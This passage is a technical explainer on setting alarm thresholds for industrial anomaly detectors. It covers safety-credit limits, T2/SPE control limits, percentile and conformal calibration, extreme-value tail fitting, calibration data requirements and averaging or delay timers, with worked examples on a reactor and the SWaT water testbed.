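Counting samples rather than faults can also make a useful detector look useless. In the running example, a budget of one false alarm a week puts the threshold at about 3.9, where the detector flags only 19% of faulty samples. But a fifteen-minute fault spans 30 decisions. The chance of at least one alarm during the fault is 99.8% if the scores are independent, and 19% if they are so similar that either all 30 pass the threshold or none do. The figure for a real plant lies between these, and an engineer can only find it by counting how many faults the detector catches.

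### Which faults, how large and how soon

In an event count, a fault counts as caught even if the alarm arrives after the damage. A limit on missed faults therefore needs a list of the faults that matter and, for each, the smallest size the detector must catch and the longest detection delay the plant can tolerate.

The delay comes from a timeline that process-safety engineers use for alarms. The Petro Solutions' *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer* marks four points on it: the fault starts, the alarm sounds, the last useful moment to complete the response passes, and the process reaches its permissible limit. The gap between the last two points is the process lag, the time the plant takes to react to what the operator has done. The longest acceptable detection delay is what remains:

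$$d_{\max} = T_{\text{limit}} - T_{\text{lag}} - T_{\text{operator}}$$

Here $T_{\text{limit}}$ is the time from the start of the fault to the limit, and $T_{\text{operator}}$ is the time the operator needs to notice the alarm, diagnose the problem and act.

Suppose a reactor runs at 80 °C and must not exceed 110 °C. The more cooling it loses, the faster its temperature climbs. The operator needs 10 minutes to diagnose the problem and open a backup supply, and the temperature takes another 15 minutes to stop rising.

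| Temperature rise per minute | Time from fault to limit | Longest acceptable detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 °C | 120 minutes | 95 minutes |
| 0.5 °C | 60 minutes | 35 minutes |
| 1 °C | 30 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 2 °C | 15 minutes | none |

No detector can help with the fastest fault, because the process reaches its limit before the operator's action could take effect. The plant needs an automatic shutdown for that fault, and an alarm would only add to the operator's load. The slowest fault leaves a detector an hour and a half, so the site could use a high threshold and still catch it.

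The hard case is the rise of 1 °C a minute. A reasonable limit might require an alarm within five minutes, or ten decisions, in at least nine out of ten such faults. If allowed one false alarm a week, the detector in the running example would meet that deadline in about 87% of them, just short of the limit. This figure assumes that scores are independent and that the fault shifts them by three standard deviations from its first minute. Real faults usually build up gradually, so the true figure would be lower.

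The operators and the process engineers can now negotiate over specific figures. On the same assumptions, allowing one false alarm a day instead of one a week would raise the share of faults caught in time from 87% to nearly 99%. If the operators refuse the extra alarms, the engineers can look for a better detector, shorten the response by moving the backup valve's controls into the control room, or install the automatic shutdown for this case too. HSE applies the same principle to conventional alarms, whose levels should leave operators enough time to carry out their defined response before the condition escalates.

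### How much protection an alarm can count for

The "nine out of ten" above was a guess, but when a fault could injure people, the site has to derive the figure from its risk assessment. In an example from Fialkowski and colleagues, a hazardous event is expected once in 10,000 years and the company's target is once in 100,000. The site must find protection that cuts the risk tenfold, and it may want to count an alarm as part of that protection.

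Functional-safety engineers measure such protection by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it doesn't work when needed. A probability of 0.1 gives a risk reduction factor of ten. IEC 61511, the main standard for safety systems in process plants, lists 0.1 as typical for an operator's response to an alarm and 0.5 to 1 for a person under stress. HSE also uses 0.1 as the typical chance that an operator fails to act correctly in a well-designed system. It allows 0.01 at best, where the site has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training and keeps checking them.

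Several rules hold the credit near ten:

- An alarm that claims a larger reduction becomes a safety function in its own right. EEMUA's *Safety Related Alarm* requires the whole chain, operator included, to meet safety integrity level 1 or higher, the graded scale that engineers use for automatic shutdown systems. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* draws the line at the same factor of ten.
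- The control system that runs the plant, and usually displays the alarms, has a ceiling of its own. Kenexis, a functional-safety consultancy, describes an IEC 61511 limit of ten on the credit for it as a protection layer, and a maximum of two credits for it in any one accident scenario.
- The equipment fails too. In the worked examples of *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection*, the hardware alone failed 4.5% of the time with an ordinary control system and 2.4% with safety-rated equipment. An alarm built on either could not reach 0.01 even with a perfect operator.

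These figures describe conventional alarms, which hardly ever miss the condition they watch for if the sensor works. A learned detector also misses faults, and those misses come on top. If $m$ is the share of fault events that it misses or catches too late, $h$ the chance that the hardware fails and $o$ the chance that the operator does, then, treating the three as independent, the chain fails with probability

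$$1 - (1-m)(1-h)(1-o)$$

Suppose a detector misses 5% of faults and runs on the ordinary control system, which has a 4.5% hardware failure rate. To keep the chain's total probability of failure at 0.1, the operator may fail only 0.8% of the time, which is lower than the lowest rate HSE allows. With the safety-rated hardware, the operator may fail 2.9% of the time, which is possible but takes exceptional care. If the detector misses 10% of faults, it uses up the entire allowance, and the chain can't reduce risk by a factor of ten.

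Stauffer and colleagues allow the 0.1 only if the action is simple and well documented and the operator has clear and reliable indications that it is needed. An anomaly score computed from 50 sensors seldom gives such an indication. It is sensible for most plants to claim no safety credit for a learned detector and to use it as an early warning ahead of conventional alarms and automatic shutdowns. The limit on missed faults then depends on the cost of repairs and lost production, which the site can weigh against the cost of false alarms.

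### Why one limit is not enough

Limits on false alarms and missed faults need to be agreed together, because a detector can meet the first by never sounding and the second by sounding continuously. A site that had agreed only on a false-alarm limit would have counted GeCo's moving threshold and reference on SWaT as a success, even though the detector then missed 95% of the attack samples.

The two limits also affect each other, because too many false alarms lead operators to miss faults even when the detector catches every one. Fialkowski and colleagues describe operators losing confidence in a safety alarm as the share of its alarms that are false rises from zero towards 50%, until they hardly respond at all. They would also give no credit to any alarm on a console that averages more than 12 alarms an hour, spends more than 5% of its time in flood, or has alarm rates that nobody monitors.

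Stauffer and colleagues give a lower figure, writing that a false-alarm rate of 25% is enough for operators to stop relying on the system. They appear to mean the share of alarms that are false, so precision would have to stay above 75%. Neither article cites an experiment for its figure, and both figures are probably best read as the judgement of experienced engineers.

Taken literally, the 25% figure is very demanding. A machine with one real fault a month and one false alarm a week has a precision of only about 19%. To reach 75% precision, the detector could raise only one false alarm for every three real alarms, or about one every three months, which is a false-alarm rate of 0.0004% on the 30-second schedule. At that rate, the detector in the running example would catch only about half of the reactor's 1 °C-a-minute cooling faults in time.

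Some safety specialists would accept many more false alarms. After the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, where a petrol tank overflowed, the Process Safety Leadership Group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009) described how high-reliability organisations set a very low threshold for intervening and investigate whatever seems wrong. These organisations therefore accept far more false alarms than is common in the process industries.

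The disagreement is partly about who answers the alarm. An operator with ten minutes to save a batch doesn't have time to check four false alarms for every real one, but an engineer reviewing yesterday's odd readings does. A single detector can serve both people with two thresholds on the same score. The higher threshold sounds an alarm on the operator's console, with written instructions for responding and a limit of one false alarm in several months. The lower one adds an entry to the engineer's morning list, where three or four false entries a day would do little harm.

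## How can a threshold be set from a false-alarm limit?

Suppose the operators in the running example accept three false alarms a day. At 2,880 decisions a day, that is a false-alarm rate of 0.104%. Normal scores follow N(0,1), and 0.104% of them lie above 3.08, so the threshold is 3.08. Scores during a fault follow N(3,1), and 47% of them lie above the threshold.

The engineer needed only the curve for normal scores to find this threshold, and the same is true of all the methods below. They cap false alarms, but the engineer has to measure missed faults separately, using faults that the plant has recorded or staged.

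In a real plant, the curve for normal scores is unknown, and the limit lies far out in its tail, where there is little data. The methods differ in how they estimate the tail and in how far an engineer can trust the result. For comparison, the figures below use a limit of 0.1%, or about 2.9 false alarms a day on the 30-second schedule.

### Control limits from a formula

The oldest method is Hotelling's $T^2$, which dates from 1947 and condenses many sensors into one number. Engineers usually pair it with the squared prediction error, or SPE. The steps are:

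1. Record normal operation and rescale every sensor to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Use principal component analysis to find the $r$ directions in which the sensors mostly vary together, and the variance $\lambda_i$ along each.
3. For a new sample $x$, compute its position $t_i$ along each direction, and the version $\hat{x}$ rebuilt from those $r$ positions alone.
4. Raise an alarm if either of these numbers passes its limit:

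$$T^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \frac{t_i^2}{\lambda_i}, \qquad \text{SPE} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$$

$T^2$ is large when the sensors move together as usual but further than usual, for instance when a pump's flow and current are both very high. SPE is large when the sensors stop moving together, for instance when the current is high and the flow is low.

*Partial Sliced Inverse Regression for Quality-Relevant Multivariate Statistical Process Monitoring* (2012) gives the distribution from which the $T^2$ limit follows. With $n$ normal samples and a false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the limit is

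$$T^2_\alpha = \frac{r(n^2-1)}{n(n-r)}\, F_{r,\,n-r}(1-\alpha)$$

where $F_{r,\,n-r}(1-\alpha)$ is a quantile of the F distribution. When $n$ is large, this is close to a quantile of the chi-squared distribution with $r$ degrees of freedom, which *Robust Multivariate Functional Control Chart* (2022) uses directly. For SPE, engineers use an approximation that Jackson and Mudholkar published in 1979. The formula in *Towards federated multivariate statistical process control (FedMSPC)* (2022) can be rearranged as

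$$\text{SPE}_\alpha = \theta_1 \Big[ 1 + h\, z_\alpha \sqrt{2c} - c\,h(1-h) \Big]^{1/h}, \qquad c = \theta_2/\theta_1^2, \qquad h = 1 - \tfrac{2}{3}\,\theta_1\theta_3/\theta_2^2$$

Here $z_\alpha$ is the matching quantile of N(0,1), and $\theta_1$, $\theta_2$ and $\theta_3$ are the sums of the first, second and third powers of the variances along the omitted directions.

Suppose a plant has 50 sensors, and ten directions account for 46 of the 50 units of variance. The other 40 directions share the remaining 4 units equally. With plenty of data and a false-alarm limit of 0.1% for each statistic, the $T^2$ threshold is 29.6 and the SPE threshold is 7.3. In normal operation, $T^2$ averages 10 and SPE averages 4.

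Two charts at 0.1% each could together produce nearly 0.2% false alarms. The software package *funcharts* (2022) therefore gives each chart half of the permitted rate, which raises the limits in this example to 31.4 and 7.6. *A Data-Driven Framework for Unsupervised Monitoring of Transmission Systems Using End-of-Line Testing* (2026), a case study at Ford, uses a separate $T^2$ chart for each of five phases of a transmission test and gives each chart a fifth of the permitted false-alarm rate.

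These limits give the intended rate only if normal readings follow a multivariate bell curve, and plant data often have heavier tails. For example, a limit of three standard deviations on a single score gives about 4 false alarms a day if the scores follow a bell curve, but 17 if they follow a t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has the same general shape but heavier tails.

The formulas also assume that successive samples are independent. Plant data rarely are, because large batches change slowly, material flows continuously and controllers feed each reading back into the process (Ahmadi Nadi, Celano and Steiner, 2025, *Investigating the performance of the Phase II Hotelling T2 chart*). The resulting error is greatest when a chart plots averages. Suppose an engineer averages five successive readings, each with a correlation of 0.8 to the one before, and sets limits three standard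 deviations either side of the mean as if the readings were independent. The standard deviation of the average is almost twice what the engineer assumed, and the false-alarm rate is 11.5% instead of 0.27%.

Ahmadi Nadi and colleagues compared two remedies. One fits a time-series model and charts its residuals. The other charts the original readings and sets the limits from their true, correlated variation. The second consistently did better. Their calculations assume the time-series model is known, but a plant would first have to estimate it from a long, stable recording.

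### A percentile of normal scores

An engineer can set the threshold without assuming a bell curve by scoring normal samples that were not used in training and taking the 99.9th percentile of their scores. This works for any detector. *funcharts* does it for $T^2$ and SPE instead of using the formulas above.

A threshold set from scores on the training data would be too low, as Cools and colleagues found with product images. Even with fresh data, a percentile is an estimate, and it is too low about as often as it is too high. Tong, Feng and Li demonstrated this on simulated data in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016). They drew 1,000 data sets, each with 1,000 samples split about evenly between two classes, and for each chose the lowest threshold that kept the observed false-alarm rate at or below 5%. Only about half of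 the thresholds had a true rate below 5%. Choosing the threshold by five-fold cross-validation did no better.

An engineer might accept those odds if the plant has no fault labels to tune on. A study of home solar heating suggests that the loss can be small. *Fault Detection in Solar Thermal Systems using Probabilistic Reconstructions* (Ebmeier, Ludwig and colleagues, 2025) used 39,878 days of records from 83 household systems. The study trained on 30 systems, held back nine that were almost free of faults, and tested on the other 44. Each day gets one anomaly score.

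They set thresholds either with labels, by maximising F1 on the test data, or without labels, by taking the 95th or 99th percentile of the scores on the nine held-back systems. The table gives F1 for four of their models. "Per system" is the average over the test systems. In its label-tuned column, each system's threshold comes from the labels of the others, as it would for a newly connected house. "Pooled" counts all test days together, and its label-tuned column uses the threshold that was best in hindsight.

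| Model | Per system: label-tuned | 95th | 99th | Pooled: label-tuned | 95th | 99th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder that also predicts its own uncertainty | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Principal component analysis, rescaled errors | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Convolutional network | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Principal component analysis, density-based | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

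For the best model, the 99th percentile matched the label-tuned threshold per system and came within 0.02 of it on the pooled days. The gap was much larger for the density-based model, so the result depends on the detector.

Luck also helped the percentile thresholds compare well with the label-tuned one. At the label-tuned threshold, the best model flagged 2.8% of the normal days, which is between the 1% and 5% implied by the 99th and 95th percentiles. This was partly because about 17% of the test days were faulty. With rarer faults, the threshold that maximises F1 would be higher, and the 95th percentile would compare much worse with it. Ebmeier and colleagues also relabelled 2,170 days with the manufacturer's engineers, after using early versions of two of their own models to choose days for review, which may favour those models. They report only F1 for the percentile thresholds, so we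 can't tell whether the 1% and 5% rates held on the new systems.

### Choosing a safer rank

Tong and colleagues propose a rule that keeps the false-alarm rate within a limit at a stated level of confidence, instead of leaving it to roughly even odds. The engineer picks the limit $\alpha$ and a small probability $\delta$ of exceeding it, then sorts the scores of $n$ fresh normal samples. The threshold is the $k$-th lowest score, where $k$ is the smallest value that keeps the probability of exceeding $\alpha$ at or below $\delta$.

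To find $k$, imagine the ideal threshold, which exactly a share $\alpha$ of normal samples would exceed. Each normal score falls below it with probability $1-\alpha$. The $k$-th lowest score is too low a threshold only if at least $k$ of the $n$ scores fall below the ideal one, which leaves at most $n-k$ above it. Adding up the chances of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to $n-k$ scores above it gives an upper limit on the risk:

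$$v(k) = \sum_{i=0}^{n-k} \binom{n}{i}\, \alpha^{i}\, (1-\alpha)^{n-i}$$

The rule takes the smallest $k$ for which $v(k) \le \delta$. The shape of the score distribution doesn't enter the calculation.

The safest choice is the highest score, $k = n$, for which $v(n) = (1-\alpha)^n$. If even that exceeds $\delta$, the rule has no answer, so the engineer needs at least

$$n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

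normal samples. A 5% limit with 95% confidence takes 59 samples, and a 0.1% limit takes 2,995.

With the minimum number of calibration scores, the threshold is the highest of those scores, which is usually stricter than necessary. The next table applies the rule to the running example for a limit of 0.1% and 95% confidence. The false-alarm rate is an average over many possible calibration sets, and the detection rate is for the threshold that gives that average.

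| Independent normal samples | Threshold | Average false-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | highest score | 0.033% | 1.0 | 34% |
| 10,000 | fifth-highest score | 0.050% | 1.4 | 39% |
| 30,000 | 21st-highest score | 0.070% | 2.0 | 42% |
| unlimited | ideal | 0.100% | 2.9 | 46% |

Being sure of the limit with only 2,995 samples therefore lowers detection by about 12 points, and more normal data recovers most of that loss. Data used to train the detector don't count toward the minimum. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that the guarantee holds however little training data there is, although a poorly trained detector will miss more faults.

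Tong and colleagues name the rule's main limitation themselves: it requires independent samples from one fixed distribution.

### Conformal p-values

Conformal methods start from the same sorted list of normal scores but express the result for each new sample as a p-value. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, describe the standard version. The engineer splits the normal data into a training set and a calibration set, trains the detector on one and scores the other. A new sample with score $s$ then gets

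$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration scores} \ge s}{n + 1}$$

If 4 of 999 calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, $p = (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005$. The detector raises an alarm when $p \le \alpha$. If the calibration samples and the new normal sample are exchangeable, the chance of a false alarm is at most $\alpha$ for any detector and any score distribution.

With $n$ calibration samples, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$. A 0.1% false-alarm limit therefore requires at least 999 calibration samples, because with fewer, no sample could raise an alarm. With exactly 999, the alarm sounds only when a score exceeds every calibration score.

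Burger (2025), in *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction*, builds control charts this way. He sets $\alpha$ to 0.0027 to match the usual limits of three standard deviations, which 0.27% of readings exceed if they follow a bell curve. This requires at least 370 calibration samples. He also proposes plotting the p-value itself, with a horizontal line at $\alpha$, so that operators don't need to understand the detector. In his simulations, the conformal chart was more sensitive than the conventional one to a shift in the mean, even on data that followed a bell curve.

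Burger describes the long-run false-alarm rate of such a chart as controlled at $\alpha$. For a single plant this is too strong. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, show that the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that could have been drawn. A plant has one calibration set and keeps it. Given that set, its true false-alarm rate follows a Beta distribution:

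$$\text{true rate} \sim \text{Beta}(\ell,\; n+1-\ell), \qquad \ell = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor$$

With 999 samples and a 0.1% limit, $\ell$ is 1. The average false-alarm rate is exactly 0.1%, but the plant's own rate has a 37% chance of being higher and a 5% chance of exceeding 0.3%, or about 9 false alarms a day. The spread relative to the average shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$, so reducing it to 10% of the average takes about 100,000 samples.

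Bates and colleagues derive an adjustment to the p-values that gives each plant its own guarantee, at a confidence level the user chooses. With 1,000 samples and 90% confidence, it raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038 and the smallest possible one from 0.001 to 0.0046. At 95% confidence, getting an adjusted p-value down to 0.001 takes at least 5,989 samples, twice as many as the rule of Tong and colleagues needs. But the guarantee covers every false-alarm limit at once, so operators can change the limit later without recalculating.

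P-values can also limit the share of alarms that are false, which equals one minus the precision. Hennhöfer and colleagues say this share is often the more relevant figure in practice. Its expected value is the false discovery rate, which the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls for a batch of samples. To hold the rate at 25% over one day, an engineer sorts the day's 2,880 p-values, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $k \times 0.25/2{,}880$, and flags the $k$ samples with the smallest p-values. If 30 samples have p-values of at most 0.0026, the engineer flags all 30. If only one sample has a low p-value, that value must be at most about 0.00009, which requires at least 11,519 calibration samples.

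In a demonstration on space shuttle data, Hennhöfer and colleagues set a target of 20% for the share of flagged samples that are false. The actual share was 18%, and the detector caught 99% of the anomalies. Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure remains valid even though all the p-values share one calibration set, but the proof requires the normal samples to be independent. The procedure also needs the whole batch, so it suits a list that an engineer reviews each morning better than a live alarm. Versions that test each sample as it arrives flag fewer samples.

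### Fitting a curve to the tail

Methods that rank scores can't set a threshold for a false-alarm rate lower than the amount of data allows. Software by Hennhöfer and colleagues gets around this by smoothing the calibration scores into a continuous curve, which allows arbitrarily small p-values, but they warn that this loses the guarantee. Extreme-value theory, which goes back to work by Fisher and Tippett in 1928, is a more principled way to estimate beyond the data. After the North Sea flood of 1953, statisticians used it to work out how high dikes in the Netherlands must be to hold back waves higher than any on record.

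Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, applied it to alarm thresholds. Their method, SPOT, works as follows:

1. Take about 1,000 scores for calibration.
2. Set a provisional threshold $t$ at their 98th percentile, which leaves about 20 scores above it.
3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which those scores exceed $t$. It has a scale $\sigma$ and a shape $\gamma$, which is positive for heavy tails, zero for exponential ones and negative for tails that end at a maximum.
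4. For a false-alarm rate $q$, with $N_t$ scores above $t$ among $n$ in total, set the alarm threshold at

$$z_q = t + \frac{\sigma}{\gamma}\left( \left(\frac{qn}{N_t}\right)^{-\gamma} - 1 \right)$$

5. As new scores arrive, raise an alarm for any above $z_q$. Add any that fall between $t$ and $z_q$ to the peaks and refit.

In the theory behind step 3, the far tail of nearly every distribution takes this one form. When Siffer and colleagues ran SPOT 100 times on normally distributed noise with $q$ at 0.1%, the threshold was close to the true 3.09 and got closer as data accumulated.

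*Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for robust modeling of heavy-tailed time series* (2021) explains that setting $t$ too high leaves too few peaks for a stable estimate, while setting it too low biases the fit by including ordinary scores. With 20 peaks, the fitted shape is uncertain by about 0.2 either way. The table shows the effect of this uncertainty in the running example. All three rows assume the same average excess over $t$, so it would be hard to tell them apart from 20 peaks.

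| Fitted shape $\gamma$ | Threshold for 0.1% | Actual false alarms | Threshold for one a week | Actual false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 3.05 | 3.3 a day | 3.59 | 3.3 a week |
| 0 | 3.15 | 2.3 a day | 4.26 | one in 33 days |
| +0.2 | 3.26 | 1.6 a day | 5.46 | one in 40 years |

Any of the three fits would do for a 0.1% limit. For a limit of one false alarm a week, the same 1,000 samples could give a threshold that the detector's score almost never reaches, even during a fault. An engineer can extrapolate a little with such a fit, but extrapolating twenty times beyond the data is guesswork, even though the formula still gives a threshold.

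SPOT has no finite-sample guarantee, and it requires independent scores from a distribution that doesn't change, though Siffer and colleagues also offer a version for drifting data. In a test on network traffic with $q$ at 0.01%, SPOT caught 86% of the attack traffic and wrongly flagged just under 4% of the rest. Both percentages are shares of traffic flows, while $q$ applies to windows of 50 milliseconds, so the higher false-alarm rate doesn't contradict the setting. The nominal rate can therefore be a poor guide to the workload unless the engineer counts the same thing the operators do.

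### How long a plant has to record

At one decision every 30 seconds, collecting 2,995 samples takes about 25 hours. But the rules apply to independent samples, and a score at 10:00:30 usually adds little information to the score at 10:00. If scores become nearly unrelated only after ten minutes, a day supplies 144 independent samples instead of 2,880.

| Method, for a 0.1% limit | Independent samples | Recording time |
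|---|---|---|
| Conformal, right on average | 999 | 7 days |
| Tail fit with SPOT | about 1,000 | 7 days |
| Rule of Tong and colleagues, 95% confidence | 2,995 | 21 days |
| Adjusted conformal p-values, 95% confidence | 5,989 | 42 days |

An alarm budget usually implies much lower rates, which are easier to handle by counting blocks of time. An engineer can calibrate on only the highest score in each ten-minute block. A limit of one false alarm a week then allows a false alarm in one block out of 1,008. The conformal rule needs 1,007 blocks, or about a week of data, and the rule of Tong and colleagues needs 3,019, or about three weeks.

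For any false-alarm limit, a plant needs a recording of normal operation about as long as the interval it will accept between false alarms, and about three times as long to be 95% sure of meeting the limit. At that confidence, a limit of one false alarm a month takes about three months of normal data, and a limit of one every six months takes about a year and a half. Faster sampling doesn't shorten this. Few plants run for a year and a half without a change that makes the early data out of date.

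### What exchangeability rules out

Exchangeability means that shuffling the calibration scores together with the new normal scores would not change their joint distribution. Independent samples from one distribution meet this condition, but Hennhöfer and colleagues note that time series generally don't, because the order of their values carries information.

A new operating regime breaks the condition outright. If a plant calibrates at full load and then moves to part load, where normal scores run one unit higher, the new scores are easy to distinguish from the calibration scores. In the running example, a threshold of 3.09 that gave 2.9 false alarms a day at full load gives 53 at part load. The p-values are still correct in a narrow sense, since the new samples do differ from the calibration data, but operators want to know whether something is broken, and the plant is working normally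 at part load.

Calibrating on data from both regimes corrects only the average false-alarm rate. If the plant spends a tenth of its time at part load and the calibration data reflect that, the threshold for a 0.1% false-alarm rate rises to 3.44. The overall rate is then correct, but about three-quarters of the false alarms occur at part load, at a rate of 21 per day of part-load operation, and detection at full load drops from 46% to 33%.

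A separate threshold for each regime avoids both problems if each regime has enough data, but start-ups often have too little. A plant that starts up once a month for two hours collects 12 independent start-up samples a month, so collecting 999 takes about seven years.

Some newer methods relax the assumption. For example, *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) replaces the plain quantile of the calibration scores with a weighted one. Such methods let the threshold change as the plant changes, which has its own risks.

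### A conformal threshold on a water plant

Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, tested a conformal threshold on the SWaT water-treatment testbed, where fixed percentile thresholds from training data had led four of five detectors to flag about 80% of normal samples. Their neural network learns which sensors and controllers influence each other and produces an anomaly score every 10 seconds. They calibrated the threshold on the score's increase since the previous reading, counting any decrease as zero. They set $\alpha$ to 0.1%, which allows about one false alarm every three hours.

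They compared this with the usual threshold, which maximises F1 on labelled data. The table covers the 41 attacks in the 2015 recordings for three kinds of input.

| Input | F1-tuned: F1 | False-alarm rate | Attacks found | Conformal: F1 | False-alarm rate | Attacks found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors and actuators | 0.77 | 0.4% | 15 | 0.03 | 0.1% | 20 |
| Network traffic with message contents | 0.74 | 0.6% | 16 | 0.02 | 0.1% | 22 |
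| Network traffic only | 0.22 | 88.1% | 36 | 0.01 | 0.1% | 9 |

On the sensor data, the conformal threshold found five more attacks with a quarter of the false alarms, but F1 fell from 0.77 to 0.03. F1 is calculated from individual samples, and a detector that responds to increases raises an alarm at the start of an attack and then mostly stops, so it leaves nearly all the attack samples unflagged. One long attack accounts for more than 40% of the attack samples in the version of the data used, and simple autoencoders reached an F1 of about 0.72 by detecting it and only four or five other attacks.

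Some of the 20 attacks may have been detected by chance. A fifteen-minute attack spans 90 readings, so random alarms on 0.1% of readings would hit about 9% of such attacks, or three or four of the 41. Koistinen and colleagues checked whether the alarms pointed to the right equipment, and found that they did for 15 of the 20 attacks. They concluded that the nine detections from network traffic alone were due to chance, because the alarms kept pointing to the wrong controllers.

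When increases are scored, a fault that builds up over an hour, like the clogging in the Munich distillation plant, may never produce a jump large enough to raise an alarm. This test could hardly reveal that weakness, because most of the attacks on SWaT were abrupt.

Koistinen and colleagues couldn't set a false-alarm limit below 0.1%, which they attribute to a calibration set that was too small and to exchangeability failing in the extreme tail. They split the data 80:10:10 in time order, so a six-day baseline leaves about 14 hours for calibration. That is roughly 5,200 readings, which would be enough if they were independent, but at one independent sample every ten minutes there are fewer than 90. They cite a view in the field that even one false alarm in six months can be too many. By the arithmetic above, a limit of one in six months would take six months of calibration data, or 18 months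 for 95% confidence.

The fixed rate also made it possible to detect drift without labels. If the plant still behaves as it did during calibration, 0.1% of readings should pass the threshold. On six days of normal operation from 2017, the share for the 2015 model rose to about 1%, or three to four alarms an hour. Many of them came from AIT201, the analyser whose normal readings had already shifted between the training and test days in 2015. Operators would notice a tenfold rise from nine alarms a day by the end of a shift. With a limit of one false alarm a week, the same rise would take days to notice, so a plant with a strict alarm threshold would do better to watch for drift with a second, looser threshold that doesn't trigger alarms.

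Koistinen and colleagues then recalibrated the threshold on the 2017 data without changing the model. The false-alarm rate returned to its limit on recordings from 2019, although each recording lasts only about four hours, so a 0.1% rate would produce only one or two false alarms. But the recalibrated model could no longer detect the attacks effectively, and neither could a model retrained on the 2017 data. They suspect that the testbed itself had changed between the recordings. The alarm count had revealed the drift in 2017, but after recalibration it seemed normal even though the detector was missing attacks.

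## Can waiting for more evidence cut both false alarms and missed faults?

The thresholds so far have applied to one sample at a time. In the running example, a limit of three false alarms a day puts the threshold at 3.08, where the detector flags 47% of faulty samples. More calibration data would not raise that share, but basing each decision on several samples can. Combining scores partly cancels random scatter without canceling the shift that a fault causes.

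### The average of four samples

The average of $n$ independent scores has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$ times that of a single score. Averaging four scores halves the standard deviation from 1 to 0.5, while the means stay at 0 in normal operation and 3 during a fault. The two bell curves are then six standard deviations apart instead of three.

With one decision for each block of four samples, the detector makes 720 decisions a day, so a limit of three false alarms a day allows a false-alarm rate of 0.42% per decision. The threshold for the block average is then 1.32, and 99.96% of blocks during a fault have an average above it. The detector has to wait two minutes for each block to fill.

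The single-sample threshold is checked four times in those two minutes, so the fair comparison is between the chance that the average raises an alarm and the chance that at least one of the four samples does. The table compares the two rules on the running example and on a milder fault that raises the scores by only one standard deviation. Both rules give three false alarms a day.

| Size of the shift | Time watched | At least one single sample above 3.08 | Average above its threshold |
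|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 minutes | 92% | 99.96% |
| 1 | 2 minutes | 7% | 26% |
| 1 | 8 minutes | 26% | 97% |

Averaging helps most with the milder fault. During such a fault, a single sample almost never reaches the threshold of 3.08, but an average of 16 samples nearly always exceeds its threshold of 0.53.

Averaging also helps with the reactor's 1 °C-a-minute cooling fault. At one false alarm a week, the single-sample threshold catches only 87% of these faults in time, while a threshold on the average of each block of four samples catches 99.3%. The ten samples before the deadline always contain at least one complete block.

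### Correlated samples add less

These gains depend on each new sample bringing new information. Suppose successive scores have a correlation of $\rho$, and scores $k$ samples apart a correlation of $\rho^k$. The variance of their average is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)\rho^k\right]$$

If neighboring samples have a correlation of 0.8, the average of four samples has a variance of 0.77, compared with 0.25 for independent samples, and a standard deviation of 0.88 instead of 0.5. The threshold for three false alarms a day rises from 1.32 to 2.32, and at that threshold the detector catches 78% of faulty blocks. In the reactor example, a detector using one block would catch only 45% of cooling faults at one false alarm a week.

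Over long windows, nine samples with this correlation are worth about one independent sample, so faster sampling gains little here too.

### Delay timers and deadbands

Plants have long used a simpler way of waiting. A delay timer holds back the alarm until several successive samples have passed the threshold. Adnan's thesis on alarm design, *Performance Assessment and Systematic Design of Industrial Alarm Systems* (2013), models the timer as a Markov process, a chain of states in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each sample above the threshold moves the chain one step towards the alarm, and each sample below it sends the chain back to the start. If every sample has an independent chance $p$ of exceeding the threshold, the expected number of samples until $n$ in a row do so is

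$$\text{ARL} = \frac{1 - p^n}{(1-p)\,p^n}$$

Statisticians call this expected number the average run length (ARL). In normal operation it measures the time between false alarms, so a longer ARL is better. During a fault it measures the detection delay. For $n = 1$ the formula reduces to $1/p$, so two-sided limits of three standard deviations give a false alarm every 370 samples on average. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* gives the same figure. Operators on shift won't see false alarms at regular intervals. With independent samples, half of the gaps between false alarms are shorter than about 70% of the average.

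A two-sample timer at the old threshold of 3.08 would cut false alarms from three a day to about one in 320 days, but the average delay for the running example's shift of 3 would grow from 1.1 minutes to 3.3. If the operators still accept three false alarms a day, the engineer can lower the threshold to 1.84. The average delay for a shift of 3 is then 1.2 minutes. For a shift of 1, it is 15 minutes, compared with 27 without the timer.

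Correlation between successive samples also removes much of this benefit. With a correlation of 0.8, more than a quarter of the normal samples above 3.08 are followed directly by another. The two-sample timer would then give a false alarm roughly every two days instead of every 320 days.

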